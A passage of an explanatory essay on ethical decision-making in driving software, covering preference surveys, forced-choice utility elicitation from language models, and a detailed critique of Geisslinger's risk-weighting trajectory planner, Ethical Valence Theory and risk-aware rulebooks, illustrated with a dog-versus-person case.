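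Their other concern is conflict between priorities. Someone who must choose between her mother and a thousand strangers may have strong reasons on both sides and no settled way of weighing them. If the survey forces an answer, she may pick one arbitrarily, and the model will treat it as a real preference. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Indecision is informative because it suggests that the options are close to a person's switching point, or that she has none. In the dog example, it would be worth knowing at which levels of risk people can no longer answer.

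This work is a mathematical model with simulated respondents, so it shows what forced choices can miss but not how often they miss it. The interviews about kidneys suggest that at least some people have such conflicts.

### Weights recovered from language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) applied forced choices to language models too. The researchers described two states of the world, asked which the model would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped and fitted a utility to every outcome. By comparing outcomes that involved different numbers of lives, they also calculated exchange rates of a kind that the driving experiment couldn't provide. Some of these rates implied that a model valued one life in one country as much as several in another.

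Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine also applies here, because a model that can reply only "A" or "B" can't reply that the lives are equal. Later work also gives reason to doubt that answers in one format reveal settled preferences. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) presented models with actions based on six kinds of moral concern, one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together, and found that their preferences were inconsistent. It did not retest the exchange rates between lives, so those might still be stable in the format used to measure them.

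Swapping the order of the options balances out a model's bias towards one position, but it can make that bias look like indifference. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, and the method would record it as exactly indifferent between saving a dog and saving a person.

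## A weighting scheme written for driving software

Driving software needs more than a weight for each kind of victim, because it has to turn sensor readings into a path and recompute that path a fraction of a second later. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an early design that does this with explicit ethical terms. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), corrects one of the paper's formulas and takes weights from a survey.

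The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It samples many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each would create for each road user.
2. It checks each path against a ceiling called the maximum acceptable risk. A path above the ceiling stays available only if there is nothing better.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost, which combines risk with comfort and progress towards the destination. If every path breaks the ceiling, only risk counts.
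4. It follows the path with the lowest cost and starts again.

Risk here means the expected harm from a collision. To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go, with a bell-shaped spread around the most likely path. This accounts for uncertainty about other people's movements but not for errors in detecting them, the kind of fault that killed KitKat. The risk to a person is the highest value at any moment along the path.

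The ceiling can replace rules about particular manoeuvres. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car overtakes a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic. With a ceiling of one in ten million, the same software stays behind the scooter, even though it has no rule about overtaking.

### How the planner estimates harm

Harm is the estimated probability that a collision causes a serious injury, meaning level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The planner first works out how abruptly the crash would change a road user's speed. For road user A, hit by B, the change is

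Δ*v* = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A second formula turns this change into harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

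The constants come from US crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Crashes on the driver's side looked worse in the records because that seat is more often occupied, so the researchers treated both sides alike.

They deliberately left out age and sex, in line with the German rules on personal features. They also declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, but giving both the same score is not neutral. The planner would treat a crash that is sure to cause a serious injury as no better than one that is sure to kill, whereas on the official US scale a serious injury counts as about a tenth of a death.

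### Four ways to count risk

The planner's risk cost has four terms. Here *R* is the risk to a road user, *n* is the number of road users, and *r*, which ranges from 0 to just under 1, is how responsible someone is for the danger.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total risk | *J*_B = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n* |
| Equality | *J*_E = sum of the differences in risk between all pairs / number of pairs |
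| Worst case | *J*_M = (largest *H*)^γ |
| Responsibility | *J*_R = *r*₁*R*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ |

The total-risk term is a harm-weighting scheme in which everyone has the same weight, divided by the number of people. The equality term makes room for fairness in the chances people face beforehand, which expected harm leaves out. The worst-case term ignores probability altogether, and the exponent γ, which is at least 1, keeps it from swamping the others. In the thesis, the terms combine as

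risk cost = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − (*w*_B/*n*)*J*_R

The last term discounts risks to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The 2022 version doesn't divide this discount by *n*. If there are two road users and one is a cyclist whose *r* is 0.6, each unit of risk to the cyclist would add 0.5*w*_B to the cost through the first term and subtract 0.6*w*_B through the last. Counting only those two terms, putting the cyclist at greater risk would reduce the cost.

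A choice between two paths shows how total risk and equality can conflict.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the first person | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Risk to the second person | 0 | 0.012 |
| Average risk | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Difference in risk | 0.02 | 0 |

Average risk favours path A and equality favours path B. On these two terms alone, path A costs less only if

0.01*w*_B + 0.02*w*_E < 0.012*w*_B

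which means that average risk must have more than ten times the weight of equality. If the first person is responsible for the danger, with an *r* of 0.5, five times is enough.

A path C could give both people a risk of 0.02. It is worse than path A for the second person and no better for the first. But if average risk and equality have equal weights, path A totals 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 and path C totals only 0.02, so the software would choose path C and endanger the second person for nobody's benefit. This can happen, with any number of road users, whenever equality has more than half the weight of average risk. Geisslinger points out that software considering only equality would choose two certain severe injuries over a small risk to one person, and gives this as a reason to combine equality with other principles, but combining them helps only if the weights are right.

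### Simulations and a survey

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights to be decided by social agreement and set them all equal for their test. They ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. For comparison, they also ran a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which doesn't account for risk.

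The researchers compared the 100 highest risks that arose under each planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Its advantage was smaller in the harm from crashes that occurred in the simulations, where total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this partly to the small number of crashes.

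The tests didn't cover the responsibility term. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so it was always up to the car to avoid a collision.

Geisslinger ran an online survey to find weights that people might accept. In one example question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unhurt. The second gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. The average risk is the same, so a participant has to choose between spreading the risk and avoiding the worst injury. Some set of weights fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of the 247 participants, compared with about 7% expected from random answers. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst case and 11.7% for equality. With these weights, the software would still choose path B over path A,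 but it would not choose path C.

Participants were mostly German men in their twenties, and their answers varied a great deal. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise, since a consensus would require weights that everyone could accept, and suggests asking people directly which weights they could accept.

The thesis then repeats the simulations with the survey's weights. Harm here is the sum of the estimated probabilities of serious injury in all the crashes, so a total of 15 means roughly 15 expected serious injuries.

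| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07 and harm to the car itself by only 0.51, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the car itself. With so few crashes, these differences could partly be due to chance.

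Minimising total risk did about as well as the combination. It caused slightly less harm overall and only slightly more to pedestrians and cyclists. The worst-case term, which the survey gave a third of the weight, did nearly as badly on its own as ignoring risk. So in these scenarios most of the benefit came from counting everyone's risk, and the fairness terms changed little.

Adding a risk ceiling of one in 100,000 to the combined planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the ceiling to one in a million raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects the simulation caused this increase, because other road users in it don't brake, so slowing down or stopping can cause a crash.

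The choice of weights also matters in later versions. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, added a term for total risk and improved the predictions. Total harm in 2,000 scenarios fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45, possibly because the new term had too much weight.

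Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the original planner for estimating risk only from the car's own point of view. When a car overtakes through a driver's blind spot, its software may have an exact planned path, but the driver doesn't know it. They simulated 683 scenarios with software that also estimates how predictable the car is to others. When the software balanced everyone's risk, the car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than when it counted only the car's own risk, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. Counting only other people's risk gave the worst overall result because it put the car in so much danger. As in the earlier simulations, the other road users didn't react.

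### What happens to the dog

Geisslinger states that the work leaves out animals, so the dog's death adds nothing to the risk cost. A 5% risk of serious injury to the person would be far above the loosest ceiling in the thesis, one in a thousand. The car would therefore choose by risk alone and hit the dog, even if there were a hundred dogs.

The planner also checks paths for collisions, so if the software registers a dog as an obstacle, the car should still avoid it when it can do so safely, such as on an empty road. But it would treat a cardboard box of the same size the same way.

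One could add the dog as another road user and multiply its harm by a weight *d*. If any collision with the person would cause a serious injury, total risk and equality would both favour sparing the dog when *d* is above 0.05, as the simple formula does. A designer might include the worst-case term to protect whoever is worst off, but it would count the person's possible injury as 1, whether the chance was 5% or one in a million. With the survey's weights, and leaving aside the passenger and any discount for responsibility, *d* would then have to exceed about 0.5, ten times the earlier threshold, even if γ were 1. A higher γ would raise the threshold further.

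### Ranking claims instead of adding risks

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a different design, Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that kind of person. In the researchers' example ranking, young pedestrians come first, then old pedestrians, young passengers and old passengers, with other adults last.

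The designers choose a moral profile, which sets how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest rank unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this puts someone of higher rank at severe risk. The theory doesn't add up harm across people, although a group's rank depends on how many high-ranking people are in it.

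In the worked example, a car must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. Under each profile, the choice reverses when the speed changes.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car runs over the pedestrian. The egoistic car hits the wall because the pedestrian's risk is also severe. At the lower speed, neither risk is severe and each car follows its usual preference. Passengers who chose the altruistic profile to protect children might be horrified to learn that the car would run over a pedestrian at 54 km/h.

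Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their theory discriminates between road users, and that the German ethics commission's rule would exclude ranking them by age. The rule might allow a ranking by vulnerability. They consider it an advantage that designers can change the ranking and the profile without rebuilding the software, and they leave open which ranking and profile are right.

The software would probably never get as far as weighing the dog, because ethical deliberation starts only when every option endangers a passenger or another road user or breaks a traffic law, and the theory counts only harm to humans. Adding dogs at the bottom of the ranking would make little difference, because the altruistic profile would still give people strict priority over them.

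A newer design avoids this by ignoring small risks. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) ranks rules instead of victims and gives each rule a threshold. If the risk to people is below the threshold on every path, the rule protecting people is satisfied, and the choice can depend on a lower-ranked rule, such as one protecting animals. Some rules can also be left unranked relative to each other. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of property safety and animal safety.

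The formalism allows several measures of risk, so designers must still choose one. Four of them give very different results for a 5% chance of a serious injury, with the injury counted as 1.

| Measure | Size of the 5% risk |
|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.05 |
| Harm that 90% of cases do not exceed | 0 |
| Average harm in the worst 10% of cases | 0.5 |
| Worst possible harm | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the car would spare the dog under the first two measures and protect the person under the others. Under the second measure, the car would disregard even a 9% chance of killing someone, so that measure would be a poor choice for a rule about human safety.

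### Whether an imperfect rule is better than none

Geisslinger and colleagues admit that their planner will make mistakes. For example, it can't tell a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for their life. They argue that perfect solutions will probably never exist, but that this shouldn't stop engineers from putting ethical considerations into software.

This is a good defence, because a planner without ethical terms still distributes risk. In the thesis, the standard planner did about five times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the combined one, although nobody had decided that they mattered less. Explicit formulas also let outsiders find mistakes, such as the missing division by *n* or the preference for path C. Mistakes are harder to find in software that learns to drive by trial and error. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025)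 trained such a system on recorded traffic to keep down a risk measure based on the planner's. Their system reduced risk compared with the others they tested, and they point out that hand-written planners need careful tuning. Anyone can read the risk formula, but the driving comes from a neural network.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) challenges the formula itself. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise its objection as being that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain situations. The worst-case term, for example, comes from Rawls, who used the idea to judge a society's basic institutions by how its worst-off members fare over their lives. He wasn't proposing that a driver should ignore how likely a crash is. A utilitarian would have no reason to include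 the equality term, so no moral theory justifies the total.

The survey supports the reply that most people are not committed to a single theory and care about total risk, fairness and the worst outcome. But people who care about several things usually have some idea of when each matters, and a fixed percentage doesn't express that. Someone might want two strangers to face equal risks and still be appalled by path C.

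Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, raises the more practical worry that fewer accidents overall can hide new inequalities in who bears the risk. The increased harm to people in other vehicles may be an example. Hölzer argues that a car facing a crash should brake by default instead of taking evasive action. In the dog case, the car would brake in its lane, which might save the dog and would not endanger anyone on the sidewalk, although there could still be a collision with a car close behind.

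A rule to brake is also explicit, and it is much easier to explain to someone who was hurt. The same is true of a rule to minimise total risk, which slightly outperformed the combined formula in Geisslinger's own simulations. The defence that an imperfect rule is better than an unexamined one supports these simpler rules just as well, so anyone who wants the formula's extra terms has to show what they add.
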